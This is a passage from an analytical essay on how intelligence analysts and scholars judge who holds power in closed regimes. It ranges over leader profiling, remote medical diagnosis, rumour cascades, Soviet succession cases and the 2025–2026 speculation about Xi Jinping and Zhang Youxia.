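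In Poland, a standard program for finding groups in networks put Donald Tusk and Jarosław Kaczyński, who are bitter political rivals, in the same cluster because it counted criticism as a connection, just as it did support. Labeling each relation as positive or negative showed 137 negative relations between them and 2 positive ones. This correction works because Polish politicians criticize each other in print. Politburo members under democratic centralism would not, and two enemies among them would share a long record of joint appearances and unanimous votes.

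Better models will probably reduce the reading errors, but they can't by themselves supply the correct answers needed to train and test a program that recognizes power. Official rank is easy to collect, but it records formal authority, and a program trained to predict it would always place a figurehead at the top. Expert scores record reputation, and a reward on a wanted list records what an enemy government believes. Even past cases that archives have since settled would be imperfect training material, because each regime has its own rules about who appears in public and what newspapers may print, and China's use of praise changed from one leader to the next.

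## Judging a leader's character and health from a distance

Besides using networks and newspaper counts to study a leader's position among other people, analysts have also tried to study the leader as a person. At-a-distance profiling means assessing a leader's personality or beliefs from speeches, biography and footage, without meeting the leader. A profile may help predict decisions if the leader is the one who makes them, but analysts can't assume this when the leader may be a figurehead. Evidence about health bears more directly on who holds power, because a leader in a coma can't make decisions.

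### Psychobiography

Psychobiography explains a leader's conduct by his life history, often starting in childhood. The psychoanalyst Walter Langer wrote the model for later work, a secret 1943 study of Hitler for the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA. According to the CIA's *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler by Walter Langer*, Langer's team searched written sources, interviewed everyone they could find who had met Hitler, and gathered over 11,000 pages of material. Langer then compared how Hitler saw himself with how the public and his associates saw him, reconstructed Hitler's early life to explain what he found, and forecast what Hitler would do.

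Langer considered eight ways Hitler's rule might end and thought suicide the most likely. Hitler shot himself on 30 April 1945, about a week before Germany surrendered. Murray (1943), a Harvard psychologist, made the same forecast in a separate report, but he had also collaborated on Langer's study, so his forecast was hardly independent. Hitler had threatened suicide several times, and an analyst might have guessed right from those threats alone, without any theory of his childhood. A later CIA article notes that people now ask whether every cornered autocrat will end as Hitler did, and that few do. Other parts of the study are unconvincing today. Lee's review of it, *Hitler*, quotes Langer's evidence for Hitler's "femininity", which included his gait and his hands. Even a correct diagnosis could not have settled how far Hitler's wishes drove Nazi policy, which historians still debate.

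Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who joined the CIA in 1965, founded a permanent unit for such studies. Post (1979), in *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit*, described how it prepared President Carter to meet Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel in September 1978. The unit worked roughly like this:

1. Ask officials which leaders they most need to understand.
2. Read the secret reports, biographies, press profiles and anything the leader has written.
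3. Send questions abroad to fill the gaps.
4. Interview people who have dealt with the leader. Post valued this most, because negotiators notice a great deal that they never put in official reports.
5. Keep watching for changes after finishing the profile.

The interviews suggested that Sadat loved the big picture and hated detail, and that Henry Kissinger had got past deadlocks by appealing to his long-range goals. Begin was the opposite. His memoirs showed him arguing with his Soviet jailers about the Soviet legal code. After Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in November 1977, the analysts noticed that he was saying "I" much more often, and they called their next paper "Sadat's Nobel Prize Complex". (He and Begin won the prize in 1978.)

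Carter said after the summit that he "wouldn't change a word" of the profiles. His praise is weak evidence of their value, since he gave it after a success and nobody knows how he would have done without them. The first study of Begin had also left open whether a man who had spent his life in opposition could compromise, which is what Carter most needed to know.

Some profiles got simple facts wrong. In 1993 the CIA told members of Congress that Jean-Bertrand Aristide, Haiti's exiled president, had received psychiatric treatment in Montreal, but the *Miami Herald* reported that the hospital had no record of him. Other profiles are hard to check. In December 1990 Post told Congress that Saddam Hussein might leave Kuwait if he saw a way to keep his power, but would be very dangerous if cornered. Saddam stayed until an American-led army drove him out, but that doesn't prove the profile wrong,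 because he may never have seen a way to leave and keep his power.

### Operational codes

Nathan Leites tried to describe leaders' beliefs instead of their personalities. In *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (1951), he searched the writings of Lenin and Stalin for working rules, such as when a Bolshevik should press an advantage or retreat. In 1969 the political scientist Alexander George reduced this approach to ten questions. Five are about how a leader sees the political world, including how hostile it is and how much anyone can control it. The other five are about the means the leader thinks are best for acting in it.

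Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young published a way to answer these questions in 1998 by scoring verbs, and software now does the work. For each verb, the program decides whether the speaker's own side ("self") or somebody else ("other") is acting. It then gives the verb a value:

| Hostile | | | Friendly | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish | Threaten | Oppose | Support | Promise | Reward |
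| −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

Suppose a leader declares, "I will certainly punish the foreign agents who attacked our great nation." "Will punish" refers to the leader's own action (self), which he has not yet taken, so it counts as a threat and scores −2. "Attacked" refers to a hostile act by someone else (other), so it scores −3.

The program combines many such verbs into indices. Three of the simpler ones are:

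- View of the political world = (friendly − hostile verbs) / all verbs, counting only others' actions
- Own strategy = the same calculation for self
- Belief in control over events = self verbs / (self verbs + other verbs)

In a hypothetical speech, a leader uses 20 verbs for his own side, 15 friendly and 5 hostile, and 30 for others, 9 friendly and 21 hostile. His own strategy scores (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5, and his view of the world scores (9 − 21)/30 = −0.4. His belief in control is his own side's share of all the verbs, 20/50 = 0.4. By these scores, he presents himself as cooperative and the world as hostile.

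### Leadership traits

Margaret Hermann's leadership trait analysis scores the same kind of text for seven traits. She describes it in a chapter of *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders*, a handbook Post edited. The table applies a simplified version of her rules to the same invented sentence.

| Trait | What the coder counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in own control | Own side's verbs that plan or start an action | "will punish": 1 of 1 |
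| Need for power | Own side's verbs that seek to gain, keep or restore power, including threats | "will punish": 1 of 1 |
| Self-confidence | "I", "me" or "my" where the speaker starts something, has authority or receives praise | "I": 1 of 1 |
| Conceptual complexity | Qualifying words ("possibly") as a share of qualifying and absolute words | "certainly": 0 of 1 |
| Task focus | Words about tasks ("plan") as a share of those and words about feelings ("suffering") | No such words |
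| Distrust of others | Mentions of outsiders that show suspicion or fear of harm | "foreign agents": 1 of 1 |
| In-group bias | Mentions of one's own group that praise it or stress its strength or honour | "our great nation": 1 of 1 |

A few remarks are too little evidence to judge a leader's character, so Hermann asks for at least 50 interview answers of 100 words or more. She compares the leader's average score on each trait with those of other leaders, then looks at how the traits combine. For example, a leader who scores high on both need for power and belief that he can control events is likely to challenge the limits on his office.

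### How good are the scores?

Hermann reported agreement between trained coders of 0.78 to 1.00 across several studies, where 1 is perfect. Software codes the same text the same way every time, but it also repeats its mistakes, such as counting a threat the leader quotes from an enemy as the leader's own. Hermann also compared profiles of 21 leaders with ratings by journalists and former officials who had dealt with them, and found an average correlation of 0.84. That is impressive, but it would be stronger evidence if it came from researchers who had not invented the method.

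The scores may describe the speechwriter rather than the leader. In 2000, Schafer and Scott Crichlow compared Bill Clinton's prepared speeches with his unscripted remarks and found that several operational code scores differed. But in 2009, Jonathan Renshon compared John F. Kennedy's public and private statements and concluded that the public ones were a fair guide to his beliefs. Hermann prefers interviews because leaders get less help with them, but leaders of closed regimes give few interviews, and colleagues or staff may edit every word of their speeches. A figurehead who repeatedly reads out "I have decided" will score high on belief in control even if someone else made the decisions.

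Few studies of leaders from a distance make forecasts that can be checked. Stephen Dyson and Matthew Parent scored years of Vladimir Putin's statements for a 2018 paper and found his beliefs fairly mainstream for a world leader, apart from a harsh attitude to terrorism and a preoccupation with control. Four years later, Putin ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The average scores would have given readers little help in judging whether he would start a large war, though the paper had not predicted peace.

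Language models could apply such codebooks to far more text. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested whether models follow a codebook's definitions, using codebooks for protests, political violence and party manifestos. Their models had 7 to 12 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's best. *Populism Meets AI* (2025) had models judge how populist a whole speech is, as human graders do, instead of counting words. The models were nearly as accurate as expert graders. The same approach should work for distrust or need for power, but a model grading Putin's speeches from 2018 has the new problem that its training data covers what he did in 2022. Researchers would have to remove names and events from the speeches, or test the model on leaders whose later conduct is not in its training data.

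### Medical intelligence

Leaders hide illness to avoid looking weak, Post told VOA, so doctors who work for intelligence agencies must diagnose patients they can't examine. *VIP Health Watch*, by Maxfield and Greger, described the CIA's programme in about 1967. Analysts began with a leader's age, weight, habits and past operations to estimate how likely each disease was. In footage, they can look for weight loss, pallor, swelling, a tremor or slurred speech. They also watch for cancelled trips and for specialists who suddenly travel. Agencies sometimes try to obtain specimens too. Israeli and Jordanian agents reportedly collected the urine of the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, when he attended King Hussein's funeral in Amman in February 1999, 16 months before Assad died.

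The CIA had an early success with Romania. On 2 July 1964 a London newspaper mentioned that David Wallace, a well-known urologist, had cancelled his appointments and left for Bucharest. Romania boasted of its own doctors, so the analysts reasoned that it would call in a Westerner only for somebody at the very top. Their files showed that the party leader, Gheorghe Gheorghiu-Dej, had had surgery in 1962 for a type of bladder polyp that often comes back as cancer. They told the White House that he might be the patient. Romanian officials kept insisting that he was well, but he died on 20 March 1965 of cancer that had spread from his urinary tract. The analysts had combined two independent clues, the journey and the old operation, neither of which would have meant much alone.

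The Shah of Iran hid his illness much better. French doctors diagnosed a cancer of the blood and lymph system in 1974 and flew to Tehran repeatedly to treat him, but no newspaper reported their travels. American officials apparently learned of it only in the autumn of 1979, months after the revolution had driven him out. The CIA also missed the illness of Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister from 1969 to 1974. FAS's *CIA on Remote Medical Diagnosis* cites an admission by the agency's doctors that they had been "entirely unaware" of a lymphoma she had for more than 12 years.

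Even well-placed sources can mislead. On 15 August 1964, eight days after President Antonio Segni of Italy had a stroke, a person close to him reported that he would die by nightfall. The CIA accordingly judged that he had only hours to live, but a month later he was sitting up in bed drinking Coca-Cola. He lived until 1972. However, he resigned in December 1964 without having returned to work, so an analyst who predicted only that he would not return to power would have been right.

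The case of Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, shows how medical information can help explain a leader's absences. When he began to miss important gatherings, some observers suspected that he was out of favour. CIA analysts knew that he weighed 300 pounds, drank heavily and had diabetes and high blood pressure. In February 1967 they recorded that he was ill "physically rather than politically" and would probably die soon. They were right that illness explained his absences, but he died on 31 March of cancer, not the heart disease they had expected.

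Their judgment of Mao Zedong was worse. They gave him poor chances of surviving another three to five years, and he lived for nine.

Insiders can also act on a bad diagnosis. According to Maxfield and Greger, a Chinese doctor who saw President Sukarno of Indonesia in severe pain in September 1965 gave him a week to live, and Indonesia's communists then launched a coup attempt before handing out their weapons. Historians still argue about who planned it, and Maxfield and Greger named no source for what the doctor said.

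### Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko

A leader's diagnosis doesn't show who is making the decisions. In April 1978 NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. has list of Brezhnev ills* reported that American intelligence believed the Soviet leader had emphysema, a non-fatal leukaemia, gout and an irregular heartbeat, but was apparently coping reasonably well. His doctor, Yevgeny Chazov, later wrote that Brezhnev had also come to depend on sedatives, which affected his ability to work. Gorbachev recalled Politburo meetings that lasted only 15 or 20 minutes to avoid tiring him.

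Aides kept Leonid Brezhnev in public view with prepared texts and short ceremonies, but the staging sometimes failed. In Baku in September 1982, he read from the wrong speech for several minutes until an aide brought him the right one. He stood in the cold on the Lenin Mausoleum for the annual parade on 7 November and died three days later.

Brezhnev's signature remained necessary throughout his rule. In December 1979 he approved sending troops into Afghanistan, but the KGB chief, Yuri Andropov, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had prepared the decision. This looks like the case Aghion and Tirole describe, in which an uninformed superior approves what his subordinates propose. But Brezhnev may well have wanted the same thing, so his approval doesn't prove that he was a figurehead.

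Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, disappeared from public view in August 1983. His kidneys were failing, but officials said he had a cold. He kept working from hospital, and at its December meeting the Central Committee promoted several of his allies. An analyst who equated absence with loss of power would have been mostly wrong. But Andropov's aide Arkady Volsky later said that Andropov had proposed, in his speech to that meeting, that Gorbachev lead the Politburo while he was ill, and that colleagues had cut the passage. If so, Andropov had lost the power to choose his deputy even though he could still promote people.

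Konstantin Chernenko took over in February 1984 with severe emphysema and struggled to read his speech at Andropov's funeral. Gorbachev increasingly chaired meetings in his place. In February 1985 Soviet television showed Chernenko voting in an election, in a room in or near his hospital that officials had fitted out to look like a polling station. Viktor Grishin, the Moscow party chief, appeared at his side then and again a few days later, when Chernenko could barely stand. Grishin seems to have hoped that viewers would take him for the heir, but Gorbachev got the job when Chernenko died on 10 March.

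### Salazar after 1968

In Portugal, the staging was for the ruler himself. António de Oliveira Salazar had been prime minister since 1932. According to his housekeeper, he hit his head in August 1968 when a deck chair gave way, though Sábado's *Salazar*, a biography, treats this as only the most widespread version. Surgeons removed a blood clot in September, and he then had a stroke. President Américo Tomás dismissed him and appointed Marcello Caetano, which the newspapers reported. Salazar returned to his official residence in February 1969, but nobody told him he had been replaced.

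There is good evidence of the pretence that Salazar still headed Portugal's government. Time's *Portugal* reported in October 1969 that he was calling cabinet meetings and that his old ministers came, even though some had left office. A second Time article that winter said that they politely ignored his directives, and that Tomás had gone several times to tell him the truth but could not find the words. Sábado also describes the pretence, though the ministers visited less often than Salazar wished, and he complained to a former bodyguard, "The ministers don't come." The best evidence is an interview in the French newspaper *L'Aurore* in September 1969, in which he spoke as head of government and criticised Caetano for refusing to join it. The Portuguese press could not repeat this, and Figueira (2017), in *A ditadura censura o ditador*, describes this as the dictatorship censoring the dictator.

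The interview doesn't prove that Salazar believed what he said, because a proud man who had guessed the truth might have played along. It also shows the limits of trait analysis, since a coder could have scored his answers for belief in control and need for power without learning that he controlled nothing outside the house.

The most famous detail has the weakest evidence. According to The Independent's *Fake news*, the Italian journalist Marco Ferrari wrote in a book that the editor of the newspaper *Diário de Notícias* made Salazar a special edition every night, leaving out all mention of Caetano's government. But Time reported during those months that Salazar's housekeeper and doctor kept newspapers and television from him, on the grounds that they would tire him. Sábado's account of his last two years doesn't mention a fake newspaper either. The editor may have printed a few such copies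 at some point, but a nightly edition for two years would have involved typesetters and printers as well. That claim needs better evidence, such as a surviving copy, than a book published half a century later.

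## How rumours and analysts' own assumptions mislead

If ten newspapers repeat the story of Salazar's special edition and all took it from Marco Ferrari's book, a reader has only one source for it. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, in which a claim from one source passes through several channels and then appears to be confirmed. Suppose the odds that a leader has fallen are 1 to 99, and a report of his fall is three times as likely if he has fallen as if he hasn't. One such report raises the probability to about 3%. Three independent reports would raise it to about 21%, but three copies of one report leave it at about 3%.

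It is hard to tell when one report copies another because newspapers and intelligence agencies conceal their sources, often from each other. In 1953 Bohlen asked whether the rumour of Beria's disgrace came only from his absence from the opera.

### Information cascades

A group can also go wrong when every member has some evidence and reasons sensibly. In an information cascade, people repeat earlier speakers' conclusions and disregard their own evidence. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the standard model in 1992. In it, people answer a yes-or-no question one after another. Each has a private clue and hears the earlier answers, but not the clues behind them.

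Suppose the question is whether a leader has lost power, and each analyst's clue is right 60% of the time.

1. The first analyst goes by his own clue.
2. If the second analyst's clue agrees with what the first one said, she says the same. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and she tosses a coin.
3. Suppose both have said that the leader has fallen, and the third analyst's clue points the other way. It cancels out the first analyst's clue. The second analyst probably had a clue of her own that the leader had fallen, so the third does best to agree with them.
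4. The fourth analyst knows that the third would have agreed whatever his clue was, and so learns nothing from him. She is in the same position as he was and also agrees, as does everyone after her.

The first two analysts are both right with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and both wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Otherwise they disagree, their clues cancel out, and the next two start afresh. The chain settles on the wrong answer 0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28) of the time, or about 37%. A single analyst would be wrong 40% of the time, so a chain of a thousand is barely more accurate than one analyst. If 101 analysts had written down their answers separately, the majority would have been wrong only about 2% of the time.

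Real analysts also hear each other's reasons, which helps. But the model still gives a reason to ask people what they thought before they heard everyone else's views. It also implies that one public fact can reverse a cascade, because so little evidence supports it. In October 2026 Hu Chunhua, a senior Chinese official, was missing from his expected seat at a ceremony, and people began to say that he had vanished. According to *中共五中全會出席率創歷史最低！33高官遭開除黨籍 「他」終於現身閉幕式* (黃, 2026), the rumour lasted until state television showed him at a party meeting a few days later.

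### Who gains from a rumour

Some people who pass on a rumour want it to be true. *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation assessment, notes that the heroes of rumours about Xi Jinping's overthrow are invariably retired leaders, although a younger challenger would be more dangerous to him. It attributes this to nostalgia for the more open years before Xi, and adds that a faction can use an anonymous rumour to find out, at little risk, who would welcome a change. Newspapers gain readers from such stories. Even the regime may benefit, according to an essay in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*, because a flood of rumours wastes foreign observers' attention.

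A rumour can be true even if the people spreading it have a motive. Its value as evidence depends on how often the same people would tell the same story if it were untrue. Rumours in March 2025 that the general He Weidong had fallen were correct, and the party expelled him that October. In November 2026 the main rumour was that Yuan Jiajun, the party chief of Chongqing, would be the next Politburo member to fall. The party instead announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party chief of Shanghai. Bishop (2026), in *Another Politburo member goes down*, suggested that the rumour might have been a misdirection, or that Yuan might still fall. Both are possible, but other people's arrests can't disprove a rumour that Yuan will fall at some unspecified time.

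### Mirror imaging and competing hypotheses

Analysts can mislead themselves without any help from rumours. Mirror imaging means assuming that foreign leaders reason as the analyst would in their place. Richards Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer, warned in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that analysts do this to fill gaps in what they know. One of his examples was India. The Bharatiya Janata Party had promised in its 1998 manifesto to give the country nuclear weapons, and in May, two months after taking office, it tested them. The CIA gave no warning. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who reviewed the failure, found that American officials had assumed the new government would behave as they would have done. To them, the tests would bring sanctions and little benefit, and campaign promises were only campaign promises. (India had also hidden its preparations from American satellites,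 so mirror imaging was not the only cause.)

Martin Petersen, a former CIA analyst of China quoted by China Heritage, warned that analysts who think "it makes no sense for them to do that" probably don't understand the organisation or the people running it. He also recommended that analysts ask what they should be seeing, but aren't, if their analysis is correct.

Heuer built a procedure around that kind of question, which he called the analysis of competing hypotheses. In outline:

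1. List all the plausible explanations before judging any of them.
2. List the evidence, including anything that ought to have appeared and hasn't.
3. Compare each piece of evidence with every explanation, and give little weight to evidence that fits them all.
4. Prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour.
5. Say which future events would change the conclusion.

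People normally start from a favourite explanation and collect whatever fits, which is easy because most evidence fits several explanations. Heuer hoped that his procedure, analysis of competing hypotheses, would correct this bias, but it has worked less well than he expected. When Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested it on intelligence analysts in 2019, they found mixed evidence that it reduced the bias. An analyst who only counts the evidence against each explanation may also give a trivial objection as much weight as a fatal one. Weighting the evidence by likelihood ratios avoids this problem, if the analyst can estimate them.

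### The claims that Xi had lost power

Rumours of Xi's downfall had circulated before. Ottinger describes in *Xi Rumors* how Indian media spread a story in September 2022 that Xi was under house arrest and that a general named Li Qiaoming would replace him. Xi had just returned from Uzbekistan and was probably in quarantine.

A longer-lasting version began after a Central Committee meeting in July 2024. On its opening day, Xinhua published and then quickly withdrew a long article called "Xi Jinping the Reformer", which some readers took for a veiled attack. That August an outlet run by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, reported that Xi was gravely ill and would hand the party to Hu Chunhua. He didn't. By 2025 the usual claim was that Zhang Youxia, the senior general under Xi on the Central Military Commission, controlled the army with the support of retired party leaders.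 Believers cited many signs, including these:

- In December 2024 *PLA Daily* praised "collective leadership".
- He Weidong disappeared in March 2025, and Miao Hua lost his seat on the commission in June. Both were generals who had been stationed in Fujian when Xi worked there.
- Xi was out of public view from 20 May to 3 June.
- On 30 June the Politburo reviewed new regulations for the party's central decision-making bodies.
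- In July Xi missed the summit of the BRICS countries, which he had attended every year since 2013.

Asia Sentinel's *Analysts Speculate Xi is Losing Power* quotes Willy Lam, a veteran China-watcher, who thought Xi would become more of a figurehead but remain leader for several years rather than be ousted in a coup.

The story spread partly by circular reporting. In podcast remarks quoted in *Xi Rumors*, Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, complained that an article in *The Spectator* had cited accounts clearly linked to Falun Gong, and that readers then trusted the claims because they were in *The Spectator*. He also complained that believers had not checked how often the same signs appeared when nothing was wrong. The party announced no Politburo meeting in May 2025, but it had announced none in May 2023 either. Xi had also disappeared from public view for similar periods before.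 SinoInsider's *Xi is 'Losing Power.' Or is He?* counts at least three, including 19 days in August 2018.

Other signs looked weaker in context. The article on collective leadership came from a military office in Luohe, appeared on a page reserved for contributions from grassroots units, and belonged to a campaign that Xi's own leadership had started. The theory about the new regulations came close to mirror imaging, because new rules for the top bodies might well restrain the leader in a constitutional state. Holly Snape, a specialist on Chinese politics, replied that the party had planned these regulations since April 2023 and that Xi had long used rules to control everyone else.

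The sceptics also relied on some weak evidence. SinoInsider's *Power and Propaganda* argues that Zhang could not be in control because he praised Xi's authority and took notes on television while Xi sat in the centre. But a general ruling through a figurehead would do the same. The same article suggested that Ma Xingrui, who had just left his post as party chief of Xinjiang, might be moving to a more important job. The party later purged him. Believers had been right that Ma was in trouble, but his purge didn't confirm their view of who had caused it.

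Ajirotutu and colleagues handled the uncertainty better. In July 2025 they set out three scenarios, in which Xi was in charge, diminished or finished. They judged the first most likely, but they also reported things it did not easily explain. For example, the Beijing Garrison, which helps protect the capital against a coup, had gone four months without a commander, the longest such vacancy since the early 1960s.

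Heuer's method shows how little most of this evidence could settle:

| Evidence | If Xi was in charge | If Zhang controlled the army |
|---|---|---|
| Xi out of view for two weeks | Fits; it had happened before | Fits |
| He Weidong and Miao Hua fall | Fits, if Xi no longer trusted them | Fits |
| State media still praise Xi | Fits | Fits, if Zhang wanted a figurehead |
| Investigators detain or charge Zhang | Fits | Very hard to explain |

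### What happened to Zhang

Zhang came under investigation in January 2026, and the party expelled him in September. AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026) summarises the grounds as corruption and disloyalty.

None of the 2025 assessments described above forecast Zhang's fall, including those by sceptics. It is still strong evidence against the believers' view. Suppose Zhang had a 5% chance of falling within six months if Xi was in charge, but only a 0.5% chance if Zhang controlled the army. Neither side would have predicted his fall, but it would have been ten times as likely if Xi was in charge.

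The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October. According to NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026), it confirmed the expulsion of 33 senior members, and only 279 of the 376 full and alternate members named in 2022 attended. It also promoted Zhang Shengmin, a general who had played a key part in Xi's anti-corruption campaign, to the Politburo. On 24 November, Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) announced the case against Chen in two sentences, without details of what he had done. He was the fourth sitting Politburo member to fall since the 2022 congress, after He Weidong, Ma Xingrui and Zhang Youxia, according to an analyst quoted in ABC News' *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026).

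Predictions that Xi would hand over the party in August 2024 had already failed before Zhang was removed. The claim that Zhang had secure control of the army is now untenable too, since he could not even protect himself. He might have held such power in mid-2025 and lost it by January, but nobody has produced good evidence of that. Someone could also argue that a third group controls Xi and removed Zhang, but Dahl objected to this kind of retreat to ever more hidden rulers.

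The events are weaker evidence against Lam's forecast of a gradual decline. Xi presented the Politburo's report at the October meeting, and Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) repeatedly calls him the "core" of the leadership, but a figurehead could receive the same treatment. The signs of a fallen Xi that Ajirotutu and colleagues had named in advance are more informative. They included a successor's rapid rise and official language disavowing Xi's way of governing. Fifteen months later, no successor had emerged, and the communiqué credited Xi with a new body of "Thought on Party Building". An exiled former naval officer has predicted that Xi will have to retire at the party congress in 2027, which nobody can check yet.

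Zhang's fall did not end the speculation about Xi's weakness. In February 2026 Wuthnow described a theory that Xi was desperately trying to keep power by eliminating rivals who were lining up against him. In 2025 people had taken the fall of Xi's supposed allies as proof that he was weak, and under the new theory the fall of the man who had supposedly defeated him is proof too. The new theory may be partly true, since Xi may well have seen Zhang as a threat. But fearing a general and being able to remove him is very different from having already lost power to him.

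### Do repeated purges show weakness?

Wuthnow checked four possible causes of the military purges against the careers of 43 senior officers who fell between 2023 and December 2025. The causes were corruption in one part of the military, a fight between factions, Xi's wish to protect his power, and a general drive to prepare for war.

Corruption in one sector could explain the early cases. Until June 2024, 13 of the 15 officers came from the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, or from the weapons procurement department, but 21 of the next 25 came from elsewhere. The factional theory fitted somewhat better, as 18 of the 43 had served in the same command or region as He Weidong, but most had no career link to either him or Miao Hua. Xi's fear of a rival could explain Zhang's fall, but few of the 43 had notable ties to Zhang. Wuthnow therefore preferred the drive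 for readiness as the explanation.

This is a good use of competing hypotheses, but almost any general's work affects readiness, so the readiness explanation was unlikely to fail the test. Wuthnow also did not report how many of the generals who kept their jobs had served with He. If about 40% of them had, the 18 overlaps are no evidence that generals lost their jobs because of ties to He.

His more interesting argument is that the purges show the limits of Xi's power as well as its extent. Xi could remove the most senior generals in the country, which his two predecessors would have found very difficult. But at a conference in 2014 he had told officers to clean up the army, and in his first few years in power he had made examples of two former vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission. Corruption still spread among men he had promoted himself. He also had to purge leaders of the military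 courts and the political department, which were supposed to keep the army honest. After January 2026 the commission consisted only of Xi and Zhang Shengmin, so it could no longer give him much military advice.

A critic could reply that the number of purges depends on how hard investigators look, and a dominant leader can safely have them look harder. It would be stronger evidence of weakness if the same offences kept appearing among officers Xi appointed after the latest purges, in offices that inspectors had already cleared of offenders.

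Even then, the weakness would not mean that someone else ruled China. A general who fakes exercise results has no say over policy, but he can stop Xi from getting the army he ordered. Fear of punishment may make this worse. Neil Thomas, an analyst at the Asia Society, told NPR that local officials facing closer inspection may take fewer risks and experiment less, which is the opposite of what Xi wants.

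## What the Soviet archives showed about Cold War judgments

Nobody can yet check most claims about how much power Xi has, but historians have been able to check many similar claims about Soviet leaders since 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and Russia opened part of the party's files. The table lists seven judgments made at the time or in the years that followed, and how they have fared.

| Judgment | What later evidence showed | Verdict |
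|---|---|---|
| Moderates in the Politburo restrained Stalin in the early 1930s | No trace of such a group in the Politburo's papers | Probably wrong |
| Stalin was a prisoner of the Politburo after the war | He delegated routine business but could ruin any of his colleagues | Wrong |
| Beria fell in 1953 in a fight between reformers and diehards | His colleagues shared most of his policies and feared his police | Mostly wrong |
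| Khrushchev's victory in 1957 showed that collective leadership was real and owed nothing to force | The defence minister refused to obey the Presidium's majority | Largely wrong |
| Rivals held Khrushchev back after 1960 | He usually dominated them | Mostly wrong |
| Unpopular policies made his fall in 1964 inevitable | The plotters thought they might well fail | Too strong |
| Gorbachev was the obvious heir in 1985 | He won unanimously, but perhaps only just | Right man, uncertain margin |

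### Stalin and his Politburo

The story of the moderates came mainly from Nicolaevsky, the émigré historian. In an anonymous "Letter of an Old Bolshevik", which a Menshevik journal printed in the winter of 1936–37, he described a Politburo that had sometimes refused Stalin. In 1932 a party official named Martemyan Ryutin had circulated a long attack on Stalin. According to Nicolaevsky, Stalin wanted him shot, but a majority including Sergei Kirov, the Leningrad party chief, would not agree. An assassin killed Kirov in December 1934, and the hardliners then prevailed. Nicolaevsky later said Bukharin had told him much of this in Paris in 1936, but Bukharin's widow denied that her husband had told him any of it.

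In the 1990s the Russian historian Oleg Khlevniuk searched the Politburo's papers for evidence of this group and found none. Kirov seldom came to Moscow for meetings and behaved as a loyal follower of Stalin, who had himself approved the milder policies of 1934. Most of the arguments Khlevniuk did find were about ministers protecting their own factories and staff. This doesn't quite disprove the story about Ryutin, because the minutes usually recorded decisions but not who had said what. But a faction that lasted for years should have left some trace in the leaders' letters to one another.

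President Truman made a similar mistake about Stalin's last years. In June 1948 he told a crowd in Oregon that he liked Stalin, but that Stalin was "a prisoner of the Politburo". *Cold Peace*, by Khlevniuk and the British political scientist Yoram Gorlizki, describes habits that an outsider might have misread. The ageing Stalin spent months at a time in the south and left most economic business to committees that met without him, but he kept control of foreign policy, the security police and his colleagues' fates. In December 1948 the Politburo voted to expel Molotov's wife from the party, and Molotov abstained. Three weeks later he wrote to Stalin that abstaining had been a political error and that he now voted for her expulsion, a clear case of power in Dahl's sense.

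A second piece of evidence comes from October 1952. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian, 2022) describes how Stalin attacked Molotov and Mikoyan in front of the Central Committee, replaced the Politburo with a Presidium of 25, and left both men out of its inner bureau. The other leaders did not know how he had drawn up the list. On 5 March 1953, while he lay dying, they cut the Presidium back and restored the two men. His colleagues had disliked the arrangement and accepted it only as long as he could enforce it.

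### The CIA and the succession

In January 1948 the CIA predicted that one man would probably succeed Stalin, most likely Molotov. The analysts admitted they had no special evidence and were trying to "analyze the thought processes" of the Soviet leaders, according to Garthoff's history of the agency's work, *Analyzing Soviet Politics and Foreign Policy*. Molotov was a sensible guess that year, because the party regarded him as Stalin's deputy. But the analysts were wrong to assume that Stalin could arrange the succession. He could ruin a possible heir, as he nearly did with Molotov, but he couldn't enforce his wishes after his death.

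Within days of Stalin's death, the CIA issued a special estimate in which it expected no immediate challenge to Malenkov and continuity in foreign policy. It also warned that a struggle for power could break out "at any time", which no event could have contradicted. Malenkov left the party Secretariat soon afterwards. On 8 April the analysts told the National Security Council that "recent Soviet moves belie many" of their predictions. By then the new leaders had withdrawn the charge that Kremlin doctors had plotted to murder them, declared an amnesty, stopped glorifying Stalin, and taken at least nine conciliatory steps abroad. The analysts now suspected that the succession was not settled after all, and they deserve some credit for saying so within a month.

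The CIA had also freed a few analysts from daily reporting to study Soviet politics in depth. Their papers, the CAESAR studies, drew on agents' reports and intercepted messages but relied mostly on the Soviet press. Ten appeared in 1953 and 1954, and the agency let the analysts contradict its official estimates. In a July 1953 study, one analyst argued that Stalin had been unable to contemplate anyone succeeding him, whereas the official view had been that he had carefully positioned an heir and might even retire. Stalin's conduct in October 1952 fits this analyst's view much better, but the study appeared after his death, too late to help predict what he would do.

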